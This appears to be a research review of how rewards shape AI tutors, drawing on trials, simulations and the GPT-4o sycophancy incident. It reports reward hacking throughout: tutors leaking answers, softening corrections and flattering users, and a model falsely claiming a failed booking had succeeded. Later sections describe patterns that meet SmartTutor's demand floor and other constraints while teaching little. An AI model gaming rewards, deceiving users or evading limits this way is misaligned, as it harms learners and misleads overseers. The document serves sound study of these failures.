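On these estimates, extra time or extra attempts could account for essentially the whole gain, though the two rows overlap and cannot be added together. However, the researchers randomised only the order of problems, and students decided how long to work. A conscientious student might spend more time on the platform and also revise more elsewhere. The researchers calculate that the effect through time would disappear if unmeasured influences on time and on exam scores had a correlation of about 0.3, which they consider moderate.

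The adaptive group's time and attempts may also partly reflect the difficulty of its problems rather than students' enthusiasm. Its problems were harder on average, and harder problems take longer. In the researchers' own model, a student of a given skill needs four times as many attempts on a very hard problem as on an easy one.

Chung and colleagues argue that difficulty alone does not explain the gain. They cite an earlier pilot that assigned difficulty at random, with 28 students in the analysis. Exam scores were 0.417 standard deviations higher for each extra level of average difficulty, but with a standard error of 0.358, this estimate is too uncertain to rule difficulty out. If it were correct, raising average difficulty by just over a third of a level would produce the whole gain of 0.15 standard deviations. Differences in which students benefited support their argument better. Harder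 problems in the pilot mainly helped students who already knew Python, whereas beginners gained most in Taipei. But this comparison relies on the same small pilot.

Bastani called the gains "essentially free" because they required no extra teaching time, but they did require more of the students' time, roughly five to seven and a half hours over the ten modules. Another group with the fixed order and the same amount of extra practice would help show whether choosing the right problems helps beyond making students work longer.

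### Why this does not test an engagement reward

The Taipei trial is the strongest evidence here that engagement can help students learn. A randomised change increased students' effort over five months and raised their scores on an exam taken without AI help. But the tutor was not rewarded for time or attempts. Engagement rose as a by-product of matching difficulty to skill, so the trial does not show what a tutor would do if it were rewarded for engagement directly.

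The tutor also had few ways to go wrong, because it could choose only the difficulty of the next problem and could not replace problems with praise or explanations. Even if its reward had favoured easy work, the quota would have limited how much easy work it could set. Students had their own reasons to continue, since they needed to complete the homework and pass the exam to earn a certificate they could use in university applications.

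Under those conditions, rewarding a tutor for minutes or attempts might have favoured very hard problems, because students had a set amount of homework and could not skip a problem. Rewarding it for problems solved per hour would have favoured setting as many easy ones as the quota allowed. In the number-line game, where players could leave at any time, a reward for minutes or attempts would have favoured easier work. An engagement reward can therefore favour easier or harder work, depending on what it counts and how freely students can leave.

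### Tutors that students do not use

Designers have a practical reason to value engagement, because a tutor cannot teach students who don't use it. The Hechinger Report describes engagement as the main weakness of earlier tutoring systems. Rigorous studies found that well-designed systems helped students learn, but many students did not want to use them. The Hechinger Report gives no figures for this reluctance, but voluntary programs offer some indication. In Refraction, for example, players in the comparison groups completed an average of 1.2 out of five concepts.

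Suppose a program raises scores by 0.30 standard deviations among students who use it properly, but only 20 per cent do. The average gain across the class is 0.06. A more appealing version that raises users' scores by only 0.20 but reaches 40 per cent of the class would increase the average gain to 0.08. If the designers made the program so easy that 80 per cent used it but gained only 0.05 each, the average gain would fall to 0.04. These numbers are invented, but they show why a designer needs to measure both use and learning.

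The Taipei trial provides little evidence about students who avoid such software, because its participants had volunteered for an optional course, and many were highly motivated, had well-educated parents or already knew some programming. There is also no sign that the adaptive order kept more students in the course. The researchers excluded similar shares of the two groups from the main analysis (26.2 per cent of the adaptive group and 26.7 per cent of the control group), and the remaining students in each group completed similar numbers of problems.

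Ken Koedinger, a pioneer of intelligent tutoring systems at Carnegie Mellon University, is trying another way to keep students involved. His team uses AI models to alert remote human tutors when a struggling student is losing focus, so that the tutors can motivate the student. Koedinger told The Hechinger Report that his team was having more success with this approach, though the article gives no results. The software in such a system would not need a reward for keeping students cheerful or online, because a person would do that.

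## Do language-model tutors learn the same shortcuts?

The Taipei algorithm could only choose how hard the next problem was, and both groups used the same chatbot. A tutor built on a language model writes its own replies, so it has many more ways to make the work easy. In simulations, such tutors learned to hand over answers when they were rewarded for the student's success on the problem. One team also found that rewarding friendliness made its tutor soften corrections. No study seems to have trained a language-model tutor for time on task or continued use and then measured what real students learned.

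### What changes when the tutor writes text

SmartTutor chose from eight actions, each with a fixed score for cognitive demand. A language model writes its replies word by word, and they aren't labelled as hints or exercises. "So what is 2 + 3?" looks like a knowledge check, but if the tutor has already reduced a long problem to that sum, the student has almost nothing left to work out. A language-model tutor may also lower demand by giving away the answer, agreeing with a mistake, or correcting it so gently that the student misses the point. Enforcing a rule such as a demand floor would first require a person or another model to score every reply.

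The reward usually has a different source too. A second language model may play the student and attempt the problem after the conversation, or act as a judge and score the conversation against written criteria. In other systems, users rate the replies. A simulated student can copy an answer from the conversation, a judge can miss an answer given away in disguised form, and a user may rate a reply highly because it saves effort.

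The training methods in most of these studies compare several conversations about the same problem and make the wording of those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose that seven of eight conversations guide the student and score 0.5, while the eighth states the answer and scores 1. The average is 0.56, so training makes stating the answer more likely, even without an instruction to do so. If all eight score the same, training favours neither guiding nor telling.

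### Rewarding success on the same problem

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model to tutor another one in maths. They used 10,000 problems that the simulated student could solve alone in 1 to 60 per cent of attempts. After each conversation, the student tried the same problem several times with the conversation still in view. The share of correct attempts is $r_{\text{sol}}$. Judge models also checked whether the tutor had leaked the solution and whether its help was suitable. If every judge accepted the conversation, $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The full reward is

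$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\lambda$$

so the tutor loses $\lambda$ whenever a judge objects. The researchers tried several penalties and tested each tutor on 500 new problems, with a judge from a different model family.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Rise in student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
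| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty for leaking solutions, training tripled the rate of leaks. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues note that tutors with low penalties stated solutions or left students only a trivial sum, even when their instructions forbade it. This is the clearest measured case of a language-model tutor learning a shortcut from its reward, though the reward was for success, not engagement.

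To deter leaks, the expected penalty must exceed the extra reward from leaking. Suppose a student succeeds 90 per cent of the time after a leak and 60 per cent after honest guidance. Leaking then earns the tutor an extra 0.3 on average, so a penalty of 0.5 should stop it. But if the judges catch only half of the leaks, the expected penalty is 0.25 and the tutor still gains by leaking. If the judges caught every leak, a penalty above 1 would always outweigh the gain, because leaking can't raise the solve rate by more than 1. The tutor with a penalty of 1.25 still leaked in 15 per cent of conversations, so either the training judges missed some leaks, the tutor had not finished learning, or the test judge was stricter.

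Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues report a trade-off between student success and good teaching. Their measurements support this, but a student who can reread the conversation can copy a leaked answer. The fall from 36.2 to 21.2 points therefore doesn't show that students learned less from the stricter tutor. The researchers acknowledge that measuring learning would require a delayed test on related problems.

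A tutor can also avoid leaks by giving little help. When the researchers removed student success from the reward and kept only the judges, the tutor leaked in 3.4 per cent of conversations but raised the solve rate by just 7.6 points.

### Testing the student on a new problem

Macina and two colleagues address the copying problem in *The Assistance Dilemma*. After the conversation, their simulated student attempts a variant of the exercise with different numbers or a different story, and it can see only its own messages from the conversation. The tutor's reward is the student's normalised learning gain, unless a judge model finds that the tutor said something false or gave away the solution. In either case, the tutor receives a fixed penalty, regardless of how much the student learned.

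The researchers removed parts of this design in turn from their smallest tutor:

| Version of the reward | Simulated learning gain | Conversations that handed over the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the two checks | 0.23 | 61% |
| Test on the same problem instead of a variant | 0.23 | 47% |

The simulated student did almost equally well whether it had built the answer or copied it. Telling the student the answer no longer earned more reward than teaching, but it didn't earn less either, so the shortcut survived training. In SmartTutor, by contrast, encouragement spread because it earned more reward than teaching. The researchers trained each version only once, so the exact percentages could change if the training were repeated.

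Leak rates from different papers aren't comparable. *The Assistance Dilemma* also tested the 2025 tutor and found that it gave away solutions in 83 per cent of conversations, far above any rate in the earlier table except the one for no penalty. The rate for the untrained model behind that tutor also rose, from 29 per cent in the first paper to 93 per cent in the second, so most of the difference must come from how the two papers tested and judged the tutors. The newer judge also counts a tutor as giving away the solution if it leaves the student only trivial work.

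Training also changed the kind of help the tutor gave. Explanations fell from 18.5 to 3.9 per cent of its moves, and requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0 to 21.8 per cent. Both changes require more of the student. However, the tutor stopped assigning independent work. The researchers attribute this to each conversation covering only one problem, whereas the benefits of independent practice appear over several. The two-action model predicted the same behaviour for a tutor near the end of a session, but here it occurred with a reward for learning.

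The choice of simulated student also matters. *StudentSim* (2026) trained chess tutors to improve the move a student makes after reading their advice. In a human study, a tutor trained with a purpose-built student simulator did better than one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. A better simulator alone would not remove the incentive to name the best move, since that also improves the student's next move.

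### A clinical tutor that gave away diagnoses and softened corrections

*ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports two shortcuts from early experiments with a tutor for ward rounds, where a doctor leads several medical students towards a diagnosis. Language models played the students and the patient. In one shortcut, the tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis early when the reward emphasised whether the group reached the correct one. This gave the students less chance to inspect the evidence and argue about it.

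When the reward emphasised friendliness or the mood of the conversation, the tutor became too agreeable, sometimes softening or avoiding a correction after a student had drawn a dangerous conclusion. Good mood is one of the usual signs of engagement, so this is the closest any of these tutoring studies comes to the engagement problem. But He and colleagues describe both shortcuts only in words, without rates or a comparison between rewards, so we cannot tell how common the behaviour was.

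Their final reward adds up a judge's scores on three groups of criteria: the structure of the reply, the analysis of each student and the group, and clinical accuracy and safety. It also includes a veto:

$$R = \begin{cases} -15 & \text{if a critical criterion scores below zero} \\ \text{sum of all scores} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The critical criteria are factual correctness, patient safety and the required format. The veto discards the other scores, so warmth and good phrasing can't make up for a dangerous answer as they could in an ordinary sum. Revealing a correct diagnosis doesn't trigger the veto, but it lowers the tutor's score because the criteria require an open question instead of an answer.

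The veto applied to 8 to 12 per cent of replies early in training and to less than 2 per cent later. He and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the tutor learned the limits. But the figures also include badly formatted replies. They come from the judge that the tutor was being trained to satisfy, so they exclude any unsafe replies the judge missed.

A comparison of different versions gives better evidence for the veto. On one set of simulated cases, a separate judge model rated the tutors from 1 to 10:

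| Version | Teaching strategy | Managing the group | Professionalism and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 8.33 | 8.41 | 8.26 |
| Without the veto | 8.30 | 8.39 | 6.92 |
| No reinforcement learning | 7.58 | 7.83 | 7.65 |

Without the veto, reinforcement learning improved the tutor's teaching scores but left it less safe than before. The first two columns don't show this decline.

He and colleagues also planted mistakes in 300 simulated cases. The student who made the mistake admitted and corrected it in the next turn in 88.5 per cent of cases, compared with 81.5 per cent for GPT-4o. These students were language models, which may accept corrections more readily than people do.

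Human judges also rated the tutor above OpenAI's o3. Three medical education experts gave it an average of 8.73 out of 10, against 8.41 for o3, and 200 medical students gave it 8.61, against 8.42. But the students rated their experience and took no test of learning. Because pleasing the student is one of the shortcuts a tutor can take, high ratings are weak evidence that it has avoided them.

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise divides the reward, using eight parts that include avoiding leaks and giving emotional support. It puts the parts on a common scale before combining them, which SmartTutor's mixture did not do. It also applies a small penalty for unnecessarily long conversations, the reverse of rewarding session length.

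With simulated students, the tutor's score for avoiding leaks rose from 41.1 to 76.5 out of 100, and its score for emotional support rose from 90.7 to 93.3. A tutor can evidently be supportive without giving more away, at least when it is rewarded for both. We can't tell from these results what a reward for emotional support alone would have done.

### Rewards from users' approval

The best evidence on approval rewards comes from outside education. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When users wanted support for harmful habits, the model learned to encourage the habits. In another setting, users asked it to book a ticket but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and the model learned to claim that the booking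 had succeeded.

The researchers wrote the simulated ratings so that harmful replies would earn approval, so it was no surprise that they did. They also call part of the set-up unrealistic. Still, the model learned to give these replies surprisingly quickly, within a few rounds of training, even though it had started with safety training and behaved well in nearly all the settings.

When only 2 per cent of the simulated users responded well to harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with the rest. The user descriptions contained fairly plain clues, such as signs that someone was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. A student's messages can also contain clues, like repeated requests for the answer. If a tutor gave answers away to only 2 per cent of students, its overall leak rate would rise by at most 2 percentage points, which a test on average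 students could easily miss.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests, so those tests could give false reassurance. Using a judge model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

None of their users was a student, and they didn't measure learning, but the booking example resembles a risk in tutoring. A student who has just made a mistake often can't tell that the tutor was wrong to approve it, so the student's rating may reward the tutor for doing so.

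A real product showed a milder version of the problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting this behaviour. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the error to too much focus on short-term feedback.

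In the usual checks, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

Like SmartTutor's mixture, this reward combined several goals, and the easiest one to satisfy seems to have gained too much influence. But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell from the incident how much the ratings contributed. GPT-4o was also a general chatbot, and its users often wanted something other than a lesson. Even so, the incident suggests that testing a tutor by students' approval can favour the kind of harmful change the test is meant to catch.

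### What easy help does to real students

Trials with real students can show whether easy answers harm them. None of the tutors in the trials below was shown to have been trained for engagement, so the results are about the effects of easy help, not why a tutor would give it.

Hamsa Bastani, who later worked on the Taipei trial, and colleagues published the best-known experiment in PNAS in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. About 1,000 Turkish high-school students practised maths without AI, with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, or with a guarded version that gave hints prepared with teachers and withheld full answers. They all then took an exam without AI.

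| Group | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Popular accounts sometimes combine the two groups' results. *GPT-4 Made Students 127% Better at Homework and 17% Worse at Math* (Ramirez, 2026) pairs the practice gain from the guarded tutor with the exam loss from the plain one in its headline. Machine Herald (2026) correctly reports that the loss occurred among students with unrestricted access.

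Students who used the plain chatbot scored higher in practice than students without AI, but lower on the exam. Rewarding a tutor for correct practice answers would therefore favour acting like the plain chatbot over leaving students alone. The same reward would favour the guarded chatbot over the plain one. But the guarded chatbot's large gain in practice did not carry over to the exam, so practice scores greatly overstated the benefit of both chatbots.

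In a larger trial in autumn 2025, the University of Maryland tested a study assistant based on GPT-4o with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course. Access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation on the course website, which included quizzes, assignments and discussion posts, by 0.90. Across all courses, including those matched only with similar courses, the reduction in grades was 0.29 standard deviations and was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

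The students who used the assistant mostly wanted quick help. According to Liu and colleagues, about 74 per cent of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, 11 per cent concerned practice or test preparation, and under 1 per cent asked for feedback on the student's own work. This pattern is consistent with easy answers replacing studying, but very few students used the assistant at all.

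Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 per cent of students with access ever opened it, and around 40 per cent of those had a single session. If the assistant affected only its users, their grades would have had to fall by about

$$\frac{0.37}{0.15} \approx 2.5$$

standard deviations on average, and their participation by 6. Neither is believable. Bartanen concludes that if the effects are real, something other than use of the assistant must have caused most of them.

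Instructors may have taught differently once their course had an assistant, or the result may be due to chance. The researchers assigned the assistant to instructors rather than individual students, so the comparison is between two groups of 15 instructors. Instructors differ in how strictly they grade and how many online activities they set, so a few unusual ones could greatly affect the result.

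Bartanen also questions whether the assistant was a tutor. It answered questions directly by default, and at the end of the term only two instructors were using the mode that guides students towards an answer. There is also no reason to blame the sycophantic update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), the university's provost said the study had no clear findings, and the university has put a wider release on hold. The trial is poor evidence that easy help harms learning, and the Turkish experiment is much stronger evidence.

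Tutors designed to hold back answers have done better, though the gains are modest. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi tested a model adapted for teaching with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools, in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Human tutors checked every message before it was sent. According to *Research Notes*, a Stanford summary, pupils who used the model solved 66 per cent of problems on later topics, while those with human tutors alone solved 61 per cent and those given fixed hints solved 56 per cent.

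In tests by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, earlier LearnLM models raised the simulated student's solve rate by less than 5 points. The versions and tasks differed, but the contrast is a reason not to judge a tutor by how much it raises a simulated student's score.

*One Click Away* reports a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Khanmigo coached students instead of giving answers, and maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The students also had Khan Academy's ordinary exercises, and the gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice, so the chatbot may have added little.

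*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students that separated the effects of the exercises from those of the AI help. One version required students to get three answers in a row right. More students then reached three in a row, but the rule by itself did not improve their results on a later test. The results were most promising when the AI tutor also helped students with their mistakes during this practice, but the gains on the later test were only marginally significant and mostly concerned material the students had already practised.

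## Which limits on a tutor's actions have been proposed, and do they hold?

A rule such as requiring three right answers in a row restricts what software can do, whatever reward it is trained on. Olukola and Rahimi proposed four restrictions for tutors and built two of them into SmartTutor. In simulation, the two together sharply reduced easy work, but neither did so alone, and a tutor could satisfy both while teaching very little. Years earlier, researchers had tried a simpler limit with real students, a minimum number of problems to solve. A tutor rewarded for speed assigned about that minimum.

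### Four constraints

The prerequisite rule (C1) lets the tutor work on a concept only if the student's estimated mastery of every prerequisite is at least 0.5. For example, a student whose estimated mastery of lists is 0.3 can't yet start on loops over lists. SmartTutor enforces this rule by action masking, which removes forbidden options before the tutor chooses.

The progress rule (C2) looks at ten interactions at a time. Let $V$ be the concepts that are open to the student but not yet mastered when the ten interactions begin, and let $k_c^t$ be the estimated mastery of concept $c$ at step $t$. The average gain must satisfy

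$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{c \in V}\left(k_c^{t+10} - k_c^{t}\right) \ge 0.0023$$

With five concepts open, the total gain must reach 0.0115, roughly what one typical teaching step adds. Olukola and Rahimi fix $V$ at the start so a tutor can't distort the average by unlocking new concepts partway through.

The demand floor (C3) requires the cognitive demand $d$ of any ten consecutive actions to average at least 0.4:

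$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+9} d(a_\tau) \ge 0.4$$

The coupling rule (C4) compares the engagement reward the tutor has collected since the session began, $E(t)$, with the mastery reward it has collected, $M(t)$. After the first ten interactions,

$$E(t) \le 1.2\,M(t)$$

Both rewards are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A tutor may therefore collect up to 20 per cent more engagement reward than mastery reward.

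Only the prerequisite rule and the demand floor affected what SmartTutor did. Olukola and Rahimi checked the other two limits afterwards from the session logs, although in *MC-CPO* they turn C2, C3 and C4 into budgets that apply during training.

### What the constrained tutor did

The constrained tutor had the same mixed reward as the earlier mixture tutor and taught the same kinds of simulated student. Under the limits, encouragement fell from 32.6 to 12.2 per cent of the tutor's actions, while exercises and challenges together rose from 7.6 to 18.6 per cent. Average demand rose from 0.308 to 0.433, and reward fell by about 17 per cent.

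| Share of checks failed | Engagement reward | Mastery reward | Mixture | Mixture with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress (C2) | 53.8% | 25.0% | 51.7% | 21.4% |
| Demand floor (C3) | 70.8% | 39.1% | 58.0% | 5.8% |
| Coupling (C4) | 67.7% | 32.9% | 70.4% | 34.5% |

Demand-floor failures, in the third column, fell from 58.0 to 5.8 per cent partly by design, because the floor was one of the limits the tutor had to obey. The improvements in progress and coupling are more informative because nothing enforced those two rules. However, the constrained tutor broke the coupling rule about a third of the time.

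Its struggling, average and advanced students gained an average of 0.013, 0.017 and 0.022 in mastery, respectively, each within 0.001 of the gain with the mastery-only tutor. They also gained more than the engagement tutor's students, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Olukola and Rahimi required a p-value below about 0.0033 because they made 15 comparisons of learning gains, and the clearest difference, for advanced students, had a p-value of 0.005.

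The paper's appendix seems to swap the labels on the learning-gain results for the mastery tutor and the mixture, since each set matches the main results only under the other's name. With the labels switched back, the p-values for the constrained tutor's lead over the mixture are between 0.046 and 0.17. This is stronger evidence of a benefit than the paper reports, but it is still not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

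Learning gains also varied far less between sessions under the limits, with a standard deviation of 0.001, compared with 0.006 to 0.009 for the mixture. The limits seem to have prevented the sessions in which a tutor settled on one action and taught almost nothing.

The evidence that the constrained tutor chose its actions well is weaker. It used each of the eight actions 8.6 to 18.4 per cent of the time, and a tutor choosing at random would use each 12.5 per cent of the time. Random choice would give an average demand of 0.46 and fall below the floor in about a quarter of windows, which is better than any of the three unconstrained tutors did. Without a random tutor for comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from good teaching decisions and how much from spreading the actions out.

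### Neither limit worked alone

Olukola and Rahimi also ran the constrained tutor with each limit switched off in turn. Together with the mixture tutor, which had neither limit, these runs cover all four combinations:

| Demand-floor failures | Floor off | Floor on |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite rule off | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| Prerequisite rule on | 68.3% | 5.8% |

Olukola and Rahimi consider the floor the most important safeguard because some sessions collapsed into a single action without it. However, their severity score, which combines the reward a tutor earns with how often it breaks the constraints, did not differ significantly between the two runs that were each missing one limit ($p = 0.285$).

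With only the prerequisite rule off, the tutor fell below the floor in 60.4 per cent of windows, about as often as the tutor with no limits, even though the floor was supposedly still active. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that the prerequisite rule had been pushing the tutor towards a wider range of actions. That might explain why removing the rule would shift the tutor towards easier actions, but an active floor should have stopped it from choosing them so often.

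The explanation is also hard to reconcile with how little the simulated students learned. All of SmartTutor's other topics depend on the first, variables and assignment. A struggling student starts at a mastery of 0.05 and gains about 0.35 over a session, so even if all of that gain went to the first topic, mastery would reach only 0.40, below the 0.5 needed to open the second. The prerequisite rule would therefore have kept a typical struggling student on variables for the whole session, so it could have done little to encourage variety.

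A simpler possibility is that switching off the prerequisite rule may have disrupted the floor, because the same part of the software handles both. Some filtering clearly continued, because this run had almost no actions that the simulator counts as unsuitable for the student's situation, whereas the mixture tutor took about 34 per session with struggling students. The constrained tutor took none. A rule about average demand wouldn't guarantee their absence, so the filter probably did more than enforce the floor. If so, we can't tell from the experiment how much the floor itself contributed.

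Even with both limits on, SmartTutor did not enforce the floor strictly, and 5.8 per cent of windows fell below it. Once the first ten actions meet the floor, a tutor can always keep meeting it by choosing challenges, because each step of the window removes an old action worth at most 1.0 and a new challenge adds 1.0. SmartTutor must therefore have sometimes allowed an easier action, perhaps because a challenge would have been unsuitable at that moment.

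### Meeting the floor without teaching much

The floor applies to an average, so a tutor can offset very easy actions with very hard ones. Six encouragements and four challenges give

$$\frac{6 \times 0 + 4 \times 1.0}{10} = 0.4$$

A tutor that repeats this pattern meets the floor in every window but spends 60 per cent of its time on encouragement, nearly twice as much as the mixture tutor did without any limit.

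The progress rule does little to prevent this. The tutor passes if even one of the four challenges raises mastery of the only open concept by 0.01, so it fails only if the challenges teach almost nothing, for instance because they are far too hard. The coupling rule is stricter here. If each of the six encouragements has its full effect, together they add 6 points of rescaled engagement reward, while the four challenges can add at most 4 points of mastery reward. The ratio is then at least 1.5, above the permitted 1.2.

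Olukola and Rahimi describe another way a tutor could get around the floor, by repeatedly setting hard exercises on concepts the student has already mastered. The prerequisites are met and average demand is 0.8, but the student makes no progress, so the tutor breaks the progress rule. They argue that the tutor would still satisfy the coupling rule, but it would eventually break that rule too if the exercises earn any engagement reward, because the engagement total keeps growing while the mastery total stays the same.

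Two other patterns are harder to rule out:

| Repeated pattern | Average demand | Rules it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Six encouragements, four challenges | 0.4 | Coupling, and progress if the challenges teach almost nothing |
| Hard exercises on mastered concepts | 0.8 | Progress, and eventually coupling |
| Detailed explanations only | 0.4 | None, if estimated mastery keeps pace with engagement |
| Easy true-or-false questions | 0.5 | None, if the software overestimates mastery |

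A detailed explanation scores exactly 0.4, so a tutor that only explains can pass the floor indefinitely. Olukola and Rahimi place the floor at the boundary between passive and active engagement in the ICAP framework, and count detailed explanations as active. But a student who only reads an explanation is passive in that framework.

A tutor that asks the true-or-false questions is exploiting the inflated mastery estimates described earlier. These estimates can satisfy the progress and coupling rules, and can let the tutor open later topics too soon under the prerequisite rule. Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that their guarantees apply to estimated mastery, which may differ from what the student knows.

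None of these four patterns would break the two limits that SmartTutor enforced. However, the tutor was unlikely to learn the first pattern, because setting a challenge now in order to give more encouragement later requires planning ahead, which a bandit doesn't do. A more capable tutor might be more likely to exploit the floor.

### What the floor could cost struggling students

Olukola and Rahimi accept that timely encouragement may help struggling students persist. But the same floor applies to every student, including one who has just failed several times.

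Suppose a tutor gives such a student three hints, two simple explanations and two encouragements. These seven actions have a total demand of 1.3. Ten actions must total at least 4.0, so the last three must add at least 2.7. Two exercises and a challenge add only 2.6, so the tutor would have to set at least two challenges and an exercise, which is very demanding work for a student who has just needed so much help.

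In the simulation, the constrained tutor did not appear to harm struggling students. Their average gain was 0.013, slightly more than with the mixture and slightly less than with the mastery tutor. However, simulated students can't quit after a run of errors, although real ones may, so the simulation omits one of the main ways the floor could harm them.

A designer could suspend the floor for a few steps after repeated failures, or lower it for students who are far behind. Either exception would need its own limit, because a tutor rewarded for engagement could gain reward by keeping students eligible for easier work. A longer window would allow more support at difficult moments, but also longer stretches of easy work.

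The progress rule has a different drawback. It gives a tutor no credit for a session spent reviewing mastered concepts, even though real students forget and spaced practice helps them remember. Applied strictly, the rule would discourage review.

### How the thresholds were set

Olukola and Rahimi first set the progress threshold at 0.02, and every tutor failed it in every window. They then lowered it to 0.0023, the level that the mastery-only tutor missed a quarter of the time. The lower threshold is useful for comparing tutors in the same simulation, but passing it is little evidence that students learn enough, because the mastery-only tutor used to set it didn't get a single struggling student to master a concept.

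They chose the coupling limit of 1.2 by judgement. It leaves room for some encouragement, and they considered a limit of 1.0 or lower too restrictive for a supportive tutor.

The demand scores matter at least as much as the floor. Olukola and Rahimi recalculated the results after reducing every score by 20 per cent, except those for encouragement and challenges. The constrained tutor's failure rate rose from 6.0 to 74.4 per cent, although its actions were the same. Its average demand had been 0.433, just above the floor, and the new scores lowered it to about 0.36. When they instead raised the scores by 20 per cent, the failure rate fell to 0.5 per cent.

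The jump to 74.4 per cent means that a claim to have met the floor depends heavily on scores that Olukola and Rahimi treat as a ranking. It doesn't mean that the method would fail, because a tutor trained with different scores would adjust its choices. A school would want to check Olukola and Rahimi's scores against what students do in response to each action.

### A quota in a university logic course

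Olukola and Rahimi write that methods for safe reinforcement learning appear not to have been applied in education. They overlook work from Min Chi's group, which had used real classes to test a tutor with limits on its actions. Shen, Sanz Ausin and colleagues describe the method in *Improving Learning & Reducing Time* (2018), and Shen's 2019 dissertation of the same title reports the experiments more fully.

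The tutor, Deep Thought, teaches undergraduates to write logic proofs. For each problem, it either shows a worked example or asks the student to solve the problem. Course instructors required every level to include at least one worked example and one problem solved by the student, and then to end with another problem solved by the student. The rule was meant to stop students from spending a whole level on one kind of work, not specifically to prevent reward hacking.

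The researchers built this rule into a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which the tutor can't see what the student knows and instead keeps a set of probabilities for the student's possible hidden states. They added a count of how often the tutor had already chosen each action. At step $t$, the tutor's state becomes

$$S_t = [b_1, \dots, b_K,\; c_1, c_2]$$

where the $b$ values are the probabilities of the $K$ hidden states, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ count the solved problems and worked examples so far. Any choice that would break the rule earns a large penalty. If a level has three practice problems and the tutor has shown two worked examples, the counts indicate that the student must solve the third. The tutor can take this into account when it makes its first choice, because it plans ahead.

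The training data came from 570 earlier students whose tutor had chosen at random among the actions the rule allowed. Those records contained no violations, so the researchers had to add artificial examples of forbidden choices and their penalties.

In the first experiment, Shen randomly assigned 190 students to one of three tutors. One learned with the rule built in, with learning gain as its reward. Another had the same reward but learned without the rule, and the software overrode its forbidden choices in class. The third chose at random, again with overrides. The three groups as a whole did not differ significantly on the final test, and neither did students with high scores on the first test. Students with low initial scores did differ:

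| Students with low initial scores | Rule built in | Rule imposed afterwards | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 15 | 37 | 40 |
| Final test score | 52.2 | 41.2 | 37.5 |
| Share of possible improvement achieved | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Hours in the tutor | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The advantage on the final test was significant over random choice ($p = 0.01$) but not quite over the tutor with overrides ($p = 0.08$). These estimates are uncertain because the first column includes only 15 students. The two tests also covered different material, so the improvement figures are only a rough guide. The 2018 paper by Shen and colleagues reports a larger gap between the constrained and random tutors, 57 against 39, based on 77 students.

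The overrides affected a large share of decisions. The tutor that learned without the rule had its choice carried out 74 per cent of the time. For a deep-learning tutor in the second experiment, the figure was 57 per cent according to the dissertation, or 51 per cent according to the 2018 paper, and that tutor did no better than random choice. Shen suggests that the overrides weakened these tutors. Among students with high initial scores, those whose tutor was overridden less often learned more per hour. However, they had also started with lower scores, and the gap depends on a cutoff Shen chose.

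### A reward for speed, held back by the quota

The second experiment is closer to the problem of easy work. Shen trained a constrained tutor to minimise the time students spent, and compared it with the deep-learning tutor and with random choice. Among students with low initial scores, those with the constrained tutor finished in 3.0 hours on average, against 4.2 with the deep-learning tutor and 3.9 with random choice. The three groups' final test scores did not differ significantly.

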